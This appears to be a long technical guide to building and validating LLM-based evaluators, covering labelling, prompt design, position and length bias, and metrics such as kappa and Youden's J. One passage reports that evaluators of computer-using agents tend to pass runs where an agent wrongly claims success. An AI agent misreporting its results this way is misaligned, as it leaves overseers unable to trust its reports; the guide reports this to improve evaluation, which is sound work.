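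A team that already has several single verdicts per output can still use them. It can keep the split of votes, not just the majority verdict, and compare it with the split of the evaluator's verdicts over repeated runs. The best measure of this kind came close to matching response sets as long as fewer than roughly 20% to 30% of the people who chose the negative verdict would also have accepted the positive one. Collecting both kinds of label for 100 outputs worked almost as well as having response sets for every output. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, warn that a single overall correlation can hide an evaluator's errors when human labels are uncertain. The team should at least report results separately for outputs on which people agreed and outputs on which they didn't.

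### One expert or several labellers

Husain's advice to rely on one expert avoids most of these problems. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation* he adds that an expert who has shaped the product is more likely to approve it. If the expert is a company leader, the team should check their assumptions against user feedback. Husain and Shankar call this expert a "benevolent dictator". They suggest that a product may be trying to do too much if every interaction needs five experts, but accept that a company working across several fields or cultures may need more than one labeller.

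Relying on a single expert has the drawback that the evaluator inherits that person's biases. Chrome for Developers accepts one expert as a start, but considers three or more the gold standard. An odd number of labellers always produces a majority on pass or fail, whereas two may disagree and have no way to settle it. Taking the majority also removes many random errors. If three labellers each get 10% of verdicts wrong, independently, their majority is wrong only 2.8% of the time. It doesn't remove errors that the labellers share, such as a common misreading of the criterion.

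Majority voting is a poor way to catch failures that labellers often miss. Suppose three labellers each miss half of the unfaithful summaries, independently of one another. The majority will also miss half, because it overrules a lone labeller who spots a problem. Under adjudication, someone reviews every disagreement and decides it on the evidence, so only the 12.5% of unfaithful summaries that all three labellers missed go unreviewed. Adjudication is clearly better for faithfulness, where one person can point to the sentence that the ticket contradicts. Voting makes more sense for matters of taste, where there may be nothing to point to.

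Labelling all 400 summaries at a minute each would take one person less than seven hours, and three people 20 hours in total. To save time, the ticket team keeps the head of support responsible for the labels and uses the agent's 100 verdicts as a check. She reviews the 20 disagreements with the agent's critiques beside her own.

### Testing whether an evaluator can replace a labeller

A team with at least three labellers can also test whether the evaluator could serve as one of them. *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge* (Calderon, Reichart and Dror, 2025) proposes a statistical test for this that needs about 50 to 100 labelled outputs. The test leaves out each labeller in turn and checks whether the evaluator matches the others at least as well as that person does.

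Suppose Ana, Chloe and the evaluator pass a summary that Ben fails. With Ben left out, the evaluator matches both remaining labellers and Ben matches neither, so the evaluator wins. With Ana left out, she and the evaluator both match Chloe but not Ben, so they tie, and the test credits the tie to both. Leaving out Chloe gives the same result.

The test then proceeds as follows:

1. For each labeller, calculate the share of outputs on which the evaluator did at least as well, and the share on which the labeller did at least as well.
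2. Subtract a margin from the labeller's share, because human labels cost more. The paper uses 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled labellers and 0.1 for crowdworkers.
3. Use a paired t-test to check whether the evaluator's share is significantly higher than the reduced share, and correct the results for having run one test per labeller.
4. Accept the evaluator as a replacement if it beats at least half of the labellers.

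The choice of margin can change the result. Suppose that on 100 summaries the evaluator does at least as well as Ben on 85, and Ben does at least as well as the evaluator on 90. The evaluator passes the comparison with Ben under the margin for experts (p is about 0.002) but not under the margin for crowdworkers (p is about 0.16). An evaluator that passes the test can therefore be slightly worse than a person but cheap enough to be worth using.

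Calderon and colleagues tried six LLMs from 2024 on ten datasets, and on nine of them at least one LLM passed the test with some prompt. The exception was MT-Bench, where Zheng and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as often as people agreed with one another. MT-Bench items averaged only about two labels each, which makes the comparison noisy. Inconsistent labellers generally make the test harder to pass, so a failure may point to a problem with the labels.

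The test has a more serious weakness when failures are rare. If three labellers agree that 5 of 100 summaries fail, an evaluator that marks every summary as acceptable ties with each of them on the other 95. It trails each labeller by only 0.05, which is well inside the margin for experts, so it passes the test without catching any failures. Calderon and colleagues offer a modified version for unbalanced labels, which a team with few failures should use.

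*AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026), a successor to the original test, handles this case better. It repeatedly draws at least three human labels for each output, replaces one at random with the LLM's label, and measures how agreement within the group changes. By default, the LLM passes if disagreement rises by no more than 10%. The measure corrects for chance, so an evaluator that passes every output would fail the test in the example above. The method also works when different people have labelled different outputs, which is common and which the original test doesn't allow for. Across 18 LLMs and 20 datasets, 35% of the pairings passed with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and 47% passed when each LLM used the best of several prompts, though trying several prompts also gives an LLM more chances to pass by luck. Omar and colleagues advise against running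 the test if human agreement is below 0.2 on their scale, which resembles kappa, because the labellers then agree too little to give the LLM a standard to match.

Neither test measures how many failures an evaluator misses. They are most useful to researchers who want to replace some labellers in a group. The ticket team has one expert whose standard it wants to reproduce, so it will rely mainly on comparing the evaluator's labels directly with hers.

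### Human agreement as a benchmark

Yan says the benchmark for an evaluator should be human performance. Managers sometimes ask for at least 90% accuracy, but he says people rarely achieve this themselves, and he often sees kappas between labellers as low as 0.2 to 0.3.

A model can agree with human labellers more than they agree with each other. Chrome for Developers says that "Your judge cannot be more aligned than the humans who built it", which is wrong as a statement about measured agreement. In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) simulated two labellers who applied the same rule with a lot of random error, and trained a simple statistical model on 1,000 of their labels. On new items, the labellers' kappa with each other averaged 0.16, while the model's kappa with them was about 0.35, because the model had learned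 the rule without copying the errors. The model could still fall below human agreement when it lacked information that the labellers used. The paper also cites an earlier review that found 20 real systems that had exceeded the agreement between their labellers.

An evaluator can agree with human labellers more often than they agree with each other. Suppose each labeller gives the right verdict 80% of the time, with independent errors. Two labellers agree when both are right or both are wrong, which happens 68% of the time. A perfect evaluator would agree with each of them 80% of the time, and with the majority of three labellers about 90% of the time. The fair human comparison for that 90% is a fourth labeller measured against the same majority, who would score about 74%. Adjudicated labels contain fewer errors, so a good evaluator should score higher against them than against one person's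 initial labels.

An evaluator that is as reliable as a person is also not always good enough. Against the head of support's original labels, the agent caught 28 of 40 failures and passed 52 of 60 good summaries. An evaluator with the same results would be about as reliable as an experienced colleague, but it would pass 30% of the summaries the head of support considers unfaithful. If an unfaithful summary could lead an agent to cut off a paying customer, the team may need an evaluator that catches more failures than the colleague did.

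## Splitting the labels and writing the first evaluator prompt

The ticket team divides its 400 labelled summaries into three sets before anyone writes a prompt. Someone who has read a summary and its label can word the prompt to suit that summary, even without meaning to. The evaluator's performance on that summary is then a poor predictor of its performance on new ones.

### Dividing the labels

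| Set | Summaries | Fail | Pass | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrations | 40 | 20 | 20 | The prompt's examples come from here. |
| Development | 160 | 60 | 100 | The team runs each draft of the prompt on these, reads the mistakes and revises. |
| Test | 200 | 80 | 120 | The team runs the finished evaluator on these once to estimate its error rates. |

The test set must be separate from the development set. Each revision of the prompt responds to mistakes on the development summaries, so the score on them can rise without the evaluator improving on others (overfitting). Demonstrations also need their own set, because the evaluator can copy a verdict that is already in its prompt. If 40 of 200 development summaries also appeared as demonstrations, an evaluator that copied those 40 verdicts and got 80% of the rest right would score 84%.

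Yan recommends a simpler split, with 75% of the labels used to work on the prompt and 25% to test it. That would give the ticket team 300 and 100 summaries, with about 40 failures in the test set. Husain and Shankar set aside 10% to 20% for demonstrations and divide the rest equally between development and test. Their split suits a prompt with demonstrations better, and its larger test set gives a more precise result. With 80 test failures, one summary changes the measured catch rate by 1.25 percentage points, compared with 2.5 points with 40. Yan's split leaves more mistakes to learn from when revising the prompt. Ordinary machine learning uses most of the data for training, but neither split does, because the model doesn't change and only a few examples fit in the prompt.

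The team draws passes and failures separately at random, so that each set gets the planned number of both. It also spreads the sources evenly across the sets. Otherwise the test set's failures might come mainly from the weaker model, whose failures are probably easier to catch.

Near-duplicates split between the development and test sets can inflate the test result. The team may have labelled two summaries of the same ticket, one from production and one from the weaker model. If one is in the development set and the other is in the test set, a rule written for the first will also help with the second. An outage can cause the same problem by producing dozens of almost identical tickets. The team therefore groups summaries by ticket and tickets by incident, then assigns each whole group to one set.

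The head of support has read all 400 summaries, so she might remember a failure from the test set and write a rule to catch it. She can still define pass and fail, since the evaluator should reproduce her judgment. A colleague who hasn't opened the test set should write the rest of the prompt.

### Writing the prompt

The prompt starts with one criterion and definitions of pass and fail. The definitions should include the boundaries the labeller found while reading, such as her rule that a summary may leave things out. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak, 2026) found that spelling out the requirements does more to prevent false alarms than to catch errors. The study varied the parts of an evaluator's prompt on 166 answers that LLMs had written from retrieved passages. Stating the requirements removed an average of 3.59 false alarms per error-free answer, more than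 any other part did. All of the improvement in finding errors came from including the passages.

The ticket team next adds demonstrations to the prompt. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge For Evaluation*, Husain traces most bad evaluator prompts to examples that have missing or very short critiques, lack variety, or leave out information that the expert used. Each of the team's demonstrations therefore includes the full ticket. A copy on SkillsMP of Husain's instructions for coding agents recommends using only clear-cut passes and failures, which should mean cases whose label nobody disputes. The login summary from the labelling stage qualifies, although it omits a question about a tablet app, and it is a more informative demonstration than a flawless summary would be.

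The prompt then requires a critique before the verdict, as Honeycomb's does. Making the evaluator give evidence in its critique can reduce false alarms. When Kumar and colleagues numbered the sentences of the source and required a citation for each alleged error, false alarms fell from 3.36 to 2.88 per error-free answer, while the share of errors found fell by only 0.5 percentage points. The ticket team numbers the messages in each ticket for the same purpose.

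Finally, a fixed answer format lets a program read the verdict. If the program can't read an answer, it should repeat the call and record the problem. Counting unreadable answers as failures would make the summaries look worse than they are.

Here is the team's first prompt, with curly brackets where the program inserts text:

```
You check summaries of customer support tickets. Decide whether
the ticket supports every statement in the summary. Ignore style,
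length and tone.

PASS: The ticket supports every statement in the summary.
A summary may leave things out and still pass.

FAIL: At least one statement contradicts the ticket, has no
support in it, or overstates what someone wrote. A promise to do
something does not show that it has happened.

EXAMPLE 1
Ticket: {full ticket, with numbered and dated messages}
Summary: The customer cancelled her subscription with immediate
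effect.
Critique: In message 3 the customer chooses to keep her access
until 30 June. "With immediate effect" contradicts this.
Verdict: FAIL

EXAMPLE 2
Ticket: {full ticket, with numbered and dated messages}
Summary: The customer could not log in after changing phones.
The agent reset his login codes, which solved the problem.
Critique: Message 1 describes the login problem, message 2 the
reset, and in message 3 the customer confirms that he can get in.
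The summary omits his question about a tablet app, but an omission
does not make a statement false.
Verdict: PASS

{one more FAIL and one more PASS in the same form}

NOW CHECK THIS SUMMARY
Ticket: {ticket}
Summary: {summary}

Write a critique that cites the number of each message you rely on.
Then write "Verdict:" followed by PASS or FAIL, and nothing more.
```

### What the evaluator needs to see

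Many errors can't be detected from the output alone. In one case that Kumar and colleagues describe, a user asked how much it costs to add a second floor to a house. The system replied that it couldn't tell from its retrieved passages, although one of them gave a range of $100 to $300 per square foot. An evaluator that received only the reply found nothing wrong in three separate runs, but it found the error when it also received the passages.

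A better model doesn't make up for missing evidence. Gemini 2.5 Flash, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 each checked 1,100 claims, with and without the source document. They were scored on balanced accuracy, which is the average of the share of bad claims flagged and the share of good claims left alone. Guessing scores 0.5. Without the document, the three models scored between 0.565 and 0.587, even though the most expensive costs 10 to 17 times as much per token as the cheapest. With the document, they scored between 0.775 and 0.795.

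Teams often have a good reference output to hand and may be tempted to add it. On news summaries, this undid most of the benefit of including the article:

| Material given with the summary | Balanced accuracy | Correct sentences wrongly flagged |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.565 | 80% |
| Reference summary | 0.552 | 85% |
| Article | 0.769 | 31% |
| Article and reference summary | 0.618 | 70% |

The likely reason is that two faithful summaries can select different facts, so the evaluator flags a true sentence because the reference doesn't mention it. References did help with questions that have one correct answer, where the evaluator scored 0.919 with the reference answer, 0.852 with the source and 0.645 with neither. This fits the earlier finding by Zheng and colleagues that GPT-4 graded mathematics better with a worked solution. The results for summaries and for questions each come from a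 single dataset, but the ticket team has good reason to leave reference summaries out of its prompt.

Irrelevant material does less harm than missing evidence, provided the right source is there too. Adding up to ten irrelevant documents to the source raised the share of errors the evaluator missed by 2 to 5 percentage points. Replacing the source with one from a different question was much worse, raising false alarms from 7.5 to 20.9 per error-free answer. With no source, there were 12.4. Husain and Shankar warn that too much context makes evaluators worse, and suggest removing one piece at a time and checking the verdicts against human labels. The ticket team starts with the whole ticket, since a few irrelevant messages probably do little harm.

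Very long tickets might need a different approach. The evaluator found almost as many errors when given only the three source sentences closest to each claim (about 11% of the source) as when given the whole source, though false alarms rose slightly. But on a set of long documents, including the source improved balanced accuracy only from 0.689 to 0.700, and selecting the evidence in advance didn't help.

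The results for longer answers are less reliable than those for the 1,100 claims. To count the errors found in longer answers, the researchers had a small LLM match the errors the evaluator reported to those that people had marked. Under a stricter matching method, the source no longer increased the count. The results for the 1,100 claims don't depend on this matching, because they compare verdicts directly with human labels.

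Missing context is more dangerous when a system automatically revises its outputs in response to the evaluator's critiques. In a test of instruction following, responses initially met 84% of their requirements. When the system was asked to revise them without a critique, they met 87%. When it instead revised them using critiques from an evaluator that couldn't see the instructions, they met 70%. An evaluator that saw the user's request but not the requirements on format and wording did nearly as much damage. A company that keeps such requirements in a separate system prompt should therefore include them in the evaluator's prompt.

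### Balancing the demonstrations

Too many passing demonstrations can make an evaluator lenient. *Your Judge Inherits Your Prompt* (Ahmad, Ahmed and Citi, 2026) tested this with Llama-3.1-8B, a small model, which judged whether answers to questions about videos matched a reference. The model judged the same 200 answers from the NExT-QA dataset each time, and only the four demonstrations in the prompt changed. People accepted 56.5% of these answers.

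| Accepted demonstrations | Answers the evaluator accepted | Wrongly accepted | Wrongly rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 of 4 | 58.0% | 33 | 30 |
| 2 of 4, first set | 55.5% | 40 | 42 |
| 2 of 4, second set | 55.0% | 33 | 36 |
| 3 of 4 | 86.0% | 66 | 7 |

With the prompt that had three accepted demonstrations, the video system's measured accuracy on the full NExT-QA test set was 82.2%, 26.8 points above the average for the other three prompts. The rise on a second dataset was 15.6 points. The video system also received the demonstrations, so some of its answers may have changed on the full sets, but the 200 identical answers show that the evaluator alone can produce a jump of this size.

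The opposite skew, with three rejected demonstrations, had no such effect. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that the model already tended to accept answers, so accepted examples strengthened that tendency while rejected ones only offset it. They could have tested this by measuring the model's internal probabilities, but didn't. They also tried only one set of demonstrations skewed each way, and the set with more accepted answers contained a different mix of question types. The result is a good reason to avoid using too many accepted examples, but only weak evidence that using too many rejected ones is always harmless.

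A team that picks demonstrations at random from production is likely to get the harmful skew. If 90% of summaries pass, four random examples will include at least three passes about 95% of the time. The simplest remedy is to use equal numbers of passes and failures, as the ticket team's prompt does. Ahmad and colleagues also recommend averaging results over at least four different draws of demonstrations and comparing them with results from a prompt that has none. With a single demonstration, measured accuracy on NExT-QA ranged from 53% to 71% depending on which of five examples they used. Adjusting the model's probabilities for "yes" and "no" might also cancel the lean, but they didn't test this. Balancing the demonstrations alone didn't make this evaluator reliable, since its kappa with people was between 0.17 and 0.36 across all the prompts.

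### One criterion per evaluator

The ticket team might also want to know whether summaries are polite and mention the customer's next step. It could put all three criteria in one prompt, but Yan has never seen an evaluator with five to ten criteria work well. When such an evaluator disagrees with people, it is hard to tell which criterion caused the disagreement. Husain and Shankar say the most common mistake they see is giving one evaluator too many criteria.

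In *Claude’s new auto eval tool*, Husain (2026) describes an apartment leasing assistant that transfers phone calls. Anthropic's tool proposed a single evaluator that passed a call only if the assistant asked for confirmation exactly once, transferred immediately after the caller agreed, stayed silent during the transfer and didn't mention its software aloud. Husain thought only the confirmation check needed an LLM, and ordinary code could handle the other three.

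The evidence for separate evaluators is mostly experience of this kind. Kumar and colleagues provide some indirect support, though they didn't compare one combined evaluator with several separate ones. On an instruction-following task, giving the evaluator a list of 25 failure types raised the share of errors it found by 7.7 percentage points, but also raised its false-alarm rate by 19 points.

A program can combine separate verdicts by passing an output only if it passes every check. The pass-all rate is the share of outputs that pass them all. A team should report the individual rates too, because they show where the failures are. If three checks each pass 90% of outputs and their failures are independent, the pass-all rate is 73%. False alarms accumulate in the same way. If five evaluators each wrongly fail 5% of good outputs, independently, an output that should pass all five has a 23%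 chance of failing at least one.

Checks also differ in importance. Husain and Shankar suggest one pass-all rate for failures that should block a release and another for tolerable ones. The ticket team would block a release over unfaithful summaries but not over slightly curt ones. Husain and Shankar discourage complicated weighted averages, because an average that rises from 3.2 to 3.7 doesn't show what improved for users.

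### Comparing outputs in pairs

When the evaluator compares two summaries for concision, it can prefer one because of where it appears in the prompt. This tendency is called position bias.

In *Disentangling and Mitigating Biases in LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation of Summaries*, Zarei, Chang and colleagues (2026) measured how the order of two summaries affects an LLM's choice between them, using 200 science articles from the *Guardian*. Four LLMs compared 1,200 pairs of summaries in both orders, with no ties allowed. Swapping the summaries reversed the winner in 24% to 53% of pairs, depending on the model and the layout of the prompt. The evaluators usually favoured the summary next to the article, so moving the article from the top of the prompt to the bottom could shift the advantage from the first summary to the second.

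The direction of position bias is hard to predict even for a single model. Yagubyan found that GPT-4o-mini preferred the first answer on 21 of 29 questions. In *BayesJudge* (2026), the same model chose whichever text came second in both orders for 273 pairs, and whichever came first for 27. Claude Haiku 4.5 favoured the second text much more strongly, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash had almost no bias. A team therefore can't correct for position by assuming that every evaluator favours the first output.

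The usual remedy, which Zheng and colleagues recommend, is to run each comparison again with the outputs swapped. Yan records a tie if the verdict changes. Suppose that in 100 comparisons the new summary wins in both orders 35 times, the old one wins in both orders 25 times, and the evaluator picks whichever summary comes second in the other 40. If the team had run each comparison only once, with the new summary always second, the new summary would have won 75 to 25. With the second run, it wins 35 to 25, with 40 ties.

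Discarding those 40 verdicts may do little harm. *Pair Difficulty Matters* (2026) argues that the comparisons that cause most of the inconsistency often matter least for ranking systems, because the two outputs are close in quality.

The evaluator can also be allowed to declare a tie. Zarei and colleagues found that when they added only this option, disagreement between the two orders rose in six of eight combinations of model and layout. Some verdicts changed from a win in one order to a tie in the other. When the evaluator judged one quality at a time, adding both the tie option and a written analysis of the two summaries before the verdict reduced disagreement by 44% to 65%. With both additions, the evaluator named the same winner in both orders in only 9% to 29% of comparisons. The study had no human labels, so it can't show whether the many ties were correct.

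Swapping doesn't remove a preference for length. In the same study, the longer summary won 74% of the comparisons with a clear winner, and 57% after the researchers made the summaries nearly equal in length. An evaluator with this preference would be a poor judge of concision, so the ticket team should check its choices against the head of support's.

### Choosing the model

Husain and Shankar advise starting with the most capable model available. If it disagrees with the labels, the team can check the prompt, the context and the labels before blaming the model. Once the prompt works, the team can try cheaper models and measure how much accuracy they lose. Small trained classifiers are also worth testing if the team needs very fast or cheap verdicts.

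Cost may matter less than teams expect. If each call uses 3,000 input tokens and 150 output tokens, then at the prices Kumar and colleagues list, the 24,000 verdicts from the earlier example would cost about $31 with Gemini 2.5 Flash and $450 with Claude Opus 4.8. A person would need 400 hours for the same work. Costs are higher for models that write long hidden reasoning, and for evaluators that check every production output, because they make far more calls.

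Husain and Shankar say the evaluator can usually be the same model as the system under test, because answering a narrow pass-or-fail question is a different task from writing the output. Models sometimes favour their own work, as GPT-5.5 did in the medical comparison by Feng and colleagues, and this matters most when a team compares outputs from different models. *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026) used GPT-5.1 to judge pairs of answers both written by GPT-5.1, so a preference for its own writing gave neither an advantage. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also graded a sample, with moderate agreement. With pass-or-fail verdicts, a model's preference for its own writing could still inflate every version's score, and the team would need to compare the verdicts with its human labels to notice.

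The team should record the exact version of the model it chooses. The four evaluators tested by Zarei and colleagues ranked the summarising systems similarly, but agreed less on individual comparisons, with kappas between evaluators of only 0.29 to 0.52. Changing the model can therefore change many verdicts even if the prompt stays the same. Husain repeats the comparison with the expert's labels whenever the evaluator's model changes.

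## Measuring the evaluator against human labels

The ticket team now runs its finished evaluator on the 200 test summaries. A confusion matrix sets the head of support's verdicts against the evaluator's:

| | Evaluator: fail | Evaluator: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Head of support: fail | 64 | 16 | 80 |
| Head of support: pass | 12 | 108 | 120 |
| Total | 76 | 124 | 200 |

The evaluator misses 16 unfaithful summaries and raises 12 false alarms. The usual measures combine the four counts in different ways:

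| Measure | Question it answers | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | How often does the evaluator agree with the head of support? | (64 + 108) ÷ 200 | 0.86 |
| Fail recall | What share of the unfaithful summaries does it catch? | 64 ÷ 80 | 0.80 |
| Pass recall | What share of the faithful summaries does it pass? | 108 ÷ 120 | 0.90 |
| Precision on fails | When it fails a summary, how often is it right? | 64 ÷ 76 | 0.84 |
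| Cohen's kappa | How far does the agreement exceed chance? | (0.86 − 0.524) ÷ (1 − 0.524) | 0.71 |
| Balanced accuracy | What would accuracy be if half the summaries were unfaithful? | (0.80 + 0.90) ÷ 2 | 0.85 |
| Youden's J | How much more often does it fail an unfaithful summary than a faithful one? | 0.80 + 0.90 − 1 | 0.70 |

Published guides disagree about which of the two recalls is the "true positive rate". In *AI Evals*, it is the share of failures that the evaluator catches, because "positive" means an error is present. In SkillsMP's *Validate Evaluator*, also by Husain, it is the share of good outputs that the evaluator passes. An evaluator that passes everything has a true positive rate of 0% under the first definition and 100% under the second, so a team should check which one its software uses.

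### Accuracy when failures are rare

The test set contains 40% failures only because the team went looking for them. Suppose that 5% of production summaries are unfaithful. A program that passed every summary without reading it would be right 95% of the time. If the evaluator keeps its two recalls, it will do this on 1,000 production summaries:

| | Evaluator: fail | Evaluator: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
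| Unfaithful | 40 | 10 | 50 |
| Faithful | 95 | 855 | 950 |

The evaluator's accuracy is 89.5%, which is lower than the accuracy of the program that passes everything. Its precision on fails drops from 0.84 to 40 ÷ 135, or about 0.30, so about seven in ten of the summaries it fails should have passed. Kappa drops from 0.71 to 0.39. The recalls haven't changed, because each is calculated within one group of summaries, so J is still 0.70, compared with 0 for the program that passes everything.

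Precision still matters to whoever reads the flagged summaries. The team has to calculate it at the production failure rate, because the test-set figure is far too optimistic.

Accuracy is equally misleading when most outputs fail. *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 27 models as evaluators of AI agents that operate computers. Each evaluator read the record of an agent's run and decided whether the agent had completed its task. Three people had independently labelled each of the 1,019 runs, and two senior reviewers settled the disagreements. On a subset of 284 difficult runs, about 70% of them failures, the best evaluator, Claude Opus 4.8, had an accuracy of 69.7%. A program that labelled every run a failure would have had about the same accuracy, but its balanced accuracy would have been only 50%, compared with 69.7% for Claude.

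The same results show that recall measured on one set of outputs may not hold on another. Claude Opus 4.8 caught 88.9% of the failed runs in the full set but 69.7% of those in the difficult subset, and Gemini 3 Flash fell from 79.8% to 44.4%. Recall depends on how hard failures are to spot, not on how common they are. Some of the ticket team's 80 test failures came from a weaker model, and if those are unusually easy to spot, the evaluator will catch less than 80% of failures in production. Because the team recorded where each summary came from, it can calculate fail recall separately for the production summaries, though from fewer cases.

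### Choosing between evaluators

When one candidate evaluator has better fail recall and another has better pass recall, the team needs a way to combine the two figures. *Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) argues for using balanced accuracy or Youden's J. Balanced accuracy is (J + 1) ÷ 2, so both rank evaluators the same way.

Their argument starts from the use of evaluators to compare systems by how often they fail. The share of outputs that an evaluator fails is:

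measured failure rate = fail recall × true failure rate + (1 − pass recall) × (1 − true failure rate)

Suppose a new prompt for the summariser cuts its true failure rate from 10% to 5%. The ticket team's evaluator will fail 0.80 × 10% + 0.10 × 90% = 17% of the old summaries and 0.80 × 5% + 0.10 × 95% = 13.5% of the new ones. The real improvement of 5 points shows up as 3.5 points, which is 0.70 × 5. Subtracting one version's equation from the other's gives the general rule:

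measured difference = J × true difference

An evaluator with a J of 1 shows the whole improvement, and one with a J of 0 shows none of it.

Collot and colleagues add that a good measure shouldn't change with the share of failures in the labelled set or with the choice of which verdict to call positive. Accuracy and kappa vary with the share of failures, while precision and F1 vary with both the share and the choice. F1, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, also ignores true negatives. If the team treats "fail" as positive, these are the good outputs that the evaluator correctly passes.

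In one of their examples, from proprietary data, two evaluators checked 1,000 outputs, of which 83 broke a safety policy. Judge A caught 63 of the violations and raised 133 false alarms, while Judge B caught 47 and raised 69. B has the higher accuracy (0.90 against 0.85) and the higher F1, but A has the higher J (0.61 against 0.49).

They also simulated 100,000 choices among three evaluators. In each case they simulated five systems with violation rates between 1% and 50%, and the best evaluator was the one that put the most pairs of systems in the right order. Balanced accuracy identified it 75.2% of the time, accuracy 67.5% and F1 61.7%. On average, the share of pairs ordered correctly was 6.7 percentage points below the best evaluator's when choosing by accuracy, and 3.3 points below when choosing by balanced accuracy. The simulated evaluators' error rates were random numbers between 0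 and 1, so half of the evaluators were worse than guessing. Real teams usually choose among candidates that are all fairly good, so the advantage of balanced accuracy may be smaller in practice.

A more basic objection is that J gives the size of the measured difference but not the noise around it. False alarms add noise, especially when failures are rare. In another of the paper's examples, 20% of outputs belong to the class the evaluators are looking for. Judge A catches 25% of them and wrongly flags 2.5% of the rest, while Judge B catches 20% and wrongly flags none. A has the higher J (0.225 against 0.20), and Collot and colleagues call it the better judge. But by the standard sample-size formula, a team that wants an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the true rate from 20% to 10% would need about 1,700 outputs per version with A and only about 1,100 with B. In the safety example, A's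 larger J and its extra noise almost cancel out.

J is therefore a good default, and much safer than accuracy, but a team shouldn't rely on it to choose between two evaluators with similar J values. If failures are rare, the one with fewer false alarms will usually detect a change sooner. A team that knows its approximate failure rate can instead compare J ÷ √(m × (1 − m)), where m is the share of outputs that the evaluator would mark as failures at that rate.

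### When one error costs more than the other

Comparing versions is only one use for an evaluator. The ticket team might also use it to hold back suspect summaries before a support agent sees them. Each verdict then has its own consequences. Suppose a false alarm costs three minutes, because the agent has to read the whole ticket, and a missed failure costs two hours, because someone has to restore an account that an agent wrongly closed. The team is considering a stricter evaluator with a fail recall of 0.95 and a pass recall of 0.70. For 1,000 summaries, 50 of them unfaithful, the costs are:

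| | Current evaluator | Stricter evaluator |
|---|---|---|
| Youden's J | 0.70 | 0.65 |
| Missed failures | 10 | 2.5 |
| False alarms | 95 | 285 |
| Time lost to missed failures | 1,200 minutes | 300 minutes |
| Time lost to false alarms | 285 minutes | 855 minutes |
| Total | 1,485 minutes | 1,155 minutes |

The stricter evaluator saves five and a half hours despite its lower J. It is the better choice whenever a missed failure takes more than about 25 times as long to deal with as a false alarm.

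Choosing an evaluator by J amounts to assuming that a missed failure is (1 − failure rate) ÷ failure rate times as harmful as a false alarm. At a failure rate of 5% that is 19 times, and at 50% the two errors are equally harmful. If the real ratio is very different, the team should calculate each evaluator's expected harm directly. Collot and colleagues accept that a safety team may prioritize very high recall on violations over everything else.

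### Evaluators that pass too much

Many evaluators are much better at recognising good outputs than at catching bad ones. Jain, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) call this agreeableness bias in *Beyond Consensus*. They had 14 LLMs write feedback on 366 incorrect programs by high-school students, then had each LLM judge the feedback from all 14. Human experts labelled the feedback from six of the LLMs. Most evaluators recognised more than 96% of the valid feedback but typically caught less than 25% of the invalid feedback.

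Their accuracy would not have shown this, because only about 7.5% of the feedback was invalid. An evaluator that passes 96% of valid feedback and catches 25% of invalid feedback has an accuracy of 91% on such data but a J of 0.21. Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the largest share of invalid feedback, 53.5%, and passed the smallest share of valid feedback, 83.8%. Its J is 0.37 but its accuracy is only about 82%, so a team choosing by accuracy would have rejected it.

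Combining the evaluators helped only a little. A majority vote of all 14 caught 19.2% of the invalid feedback. Rejecting any feedback that at least four evaluators rejected caught 30.9% and still passed 95.5% of the valid feedback. Jain and colleagues needed labelled data to find that four was the best threshold.

These figures come from one difficult task and from old models. The bias is weaker but still common among the newer models that Sun and colleagues tested. Wrongly accepted runs outnumbered wrongly rejected ones by three to one overall, and by about two to one for the strongest evaluators. Claude Opus 4.8 was nearly balanced, correctly identifying 91.1% of successes and 88.9% of failures. A few models, including GPT-5.2, were too strict.

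Sun and colleagues also have a plausible explanation for the leniency: the evaluators seem to rely on the agent's own account of what it did, so an agent that wrongly reports success often passes. Removing the agent's written thoughts and actions from the record changed 22.7% of verdicts, whereas changing which screenshots the evaluator was given changed only 5% to 7%, no more than running the same evaluator twice. A ticket summary contains no claim about its own success, so the ticket team's evaluator may be less exposed to this problem.

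The direction of the errors also depends on the prompt and the model. Vaugrante and Hagendorff had ten recent models check answers to very hard questions against the correct answers. Wrong acceptances made up 81.3% of the evaluators' errors with a minimal prompt and 52.4% with a long, detailed one, although accuracy hardly changed. On 124 questions where almost all the evaluators agreed, GPT-5.5's errors were all wrong rejections and Gemini 3.7 Flash's were all wrong acceptances. The average accuracy of 96.5% is probably too high, because the researchers took most of their labels from the evaluators' own consensus. In *SLMJury* (2026), a test of small models, roughly 60% to 65% of the three best evaluators' errors were wrong acceptances.

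### How precise the measured recalls are

The ticket team would have measured slightly different recalls on a different 200 summaries. A 95% confidence interval gives the range of true recalls that are reasonably compatible with the measured recall. The intervals below use Wilson's method, which works better than the simplest formula when a sample is small or a rate is close to 100%.

| Result | Measured recall | 95% confidence interval |
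|---|---|---|
| 64 of 80 failures caught | 80% | 70% to 87% |
| 108 of 120 good summaries passed | 90% | 83% to 94% |
| 8 of 10 failures caught | 80% | 49% to 94% |
| 9 of 10 good summaries passed | 90% | 60% to 98% |
| 10 of 10 failures caught | 100% | 72% to 100% |

The last three rows show what a team could learn from a test of only 20 summaries, half of them failures. An evaluator that catches eight of the ten failures might miss half of all failures in wider use. Even catching all ten is weak evidence, because an evaluator with a true fail recall of 80% has an 11% chance of doing so. A random production sample of the same size would be less informative, since at a failure rate of 5% it would contain only one failure on average.

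An evaluator can easily score well on a small test by chance. Langfuse, which makes software for monitoring LLM applications, tests an evaluator on 35 conversations in its guide to checking evaluators. The evaluator has to recognise which conversations the system escalated, and it correctly identifies 13 of the 14 that were escalated and all 21 that were not. Langfuse concludes that both rates clear a threshold of 0.90. But the 95% confidence interval for 13 of 14 runs from 69% to 99%, and an evaluator with a true recall of only 80% would identify at least 13 of the 14 about one time in five.

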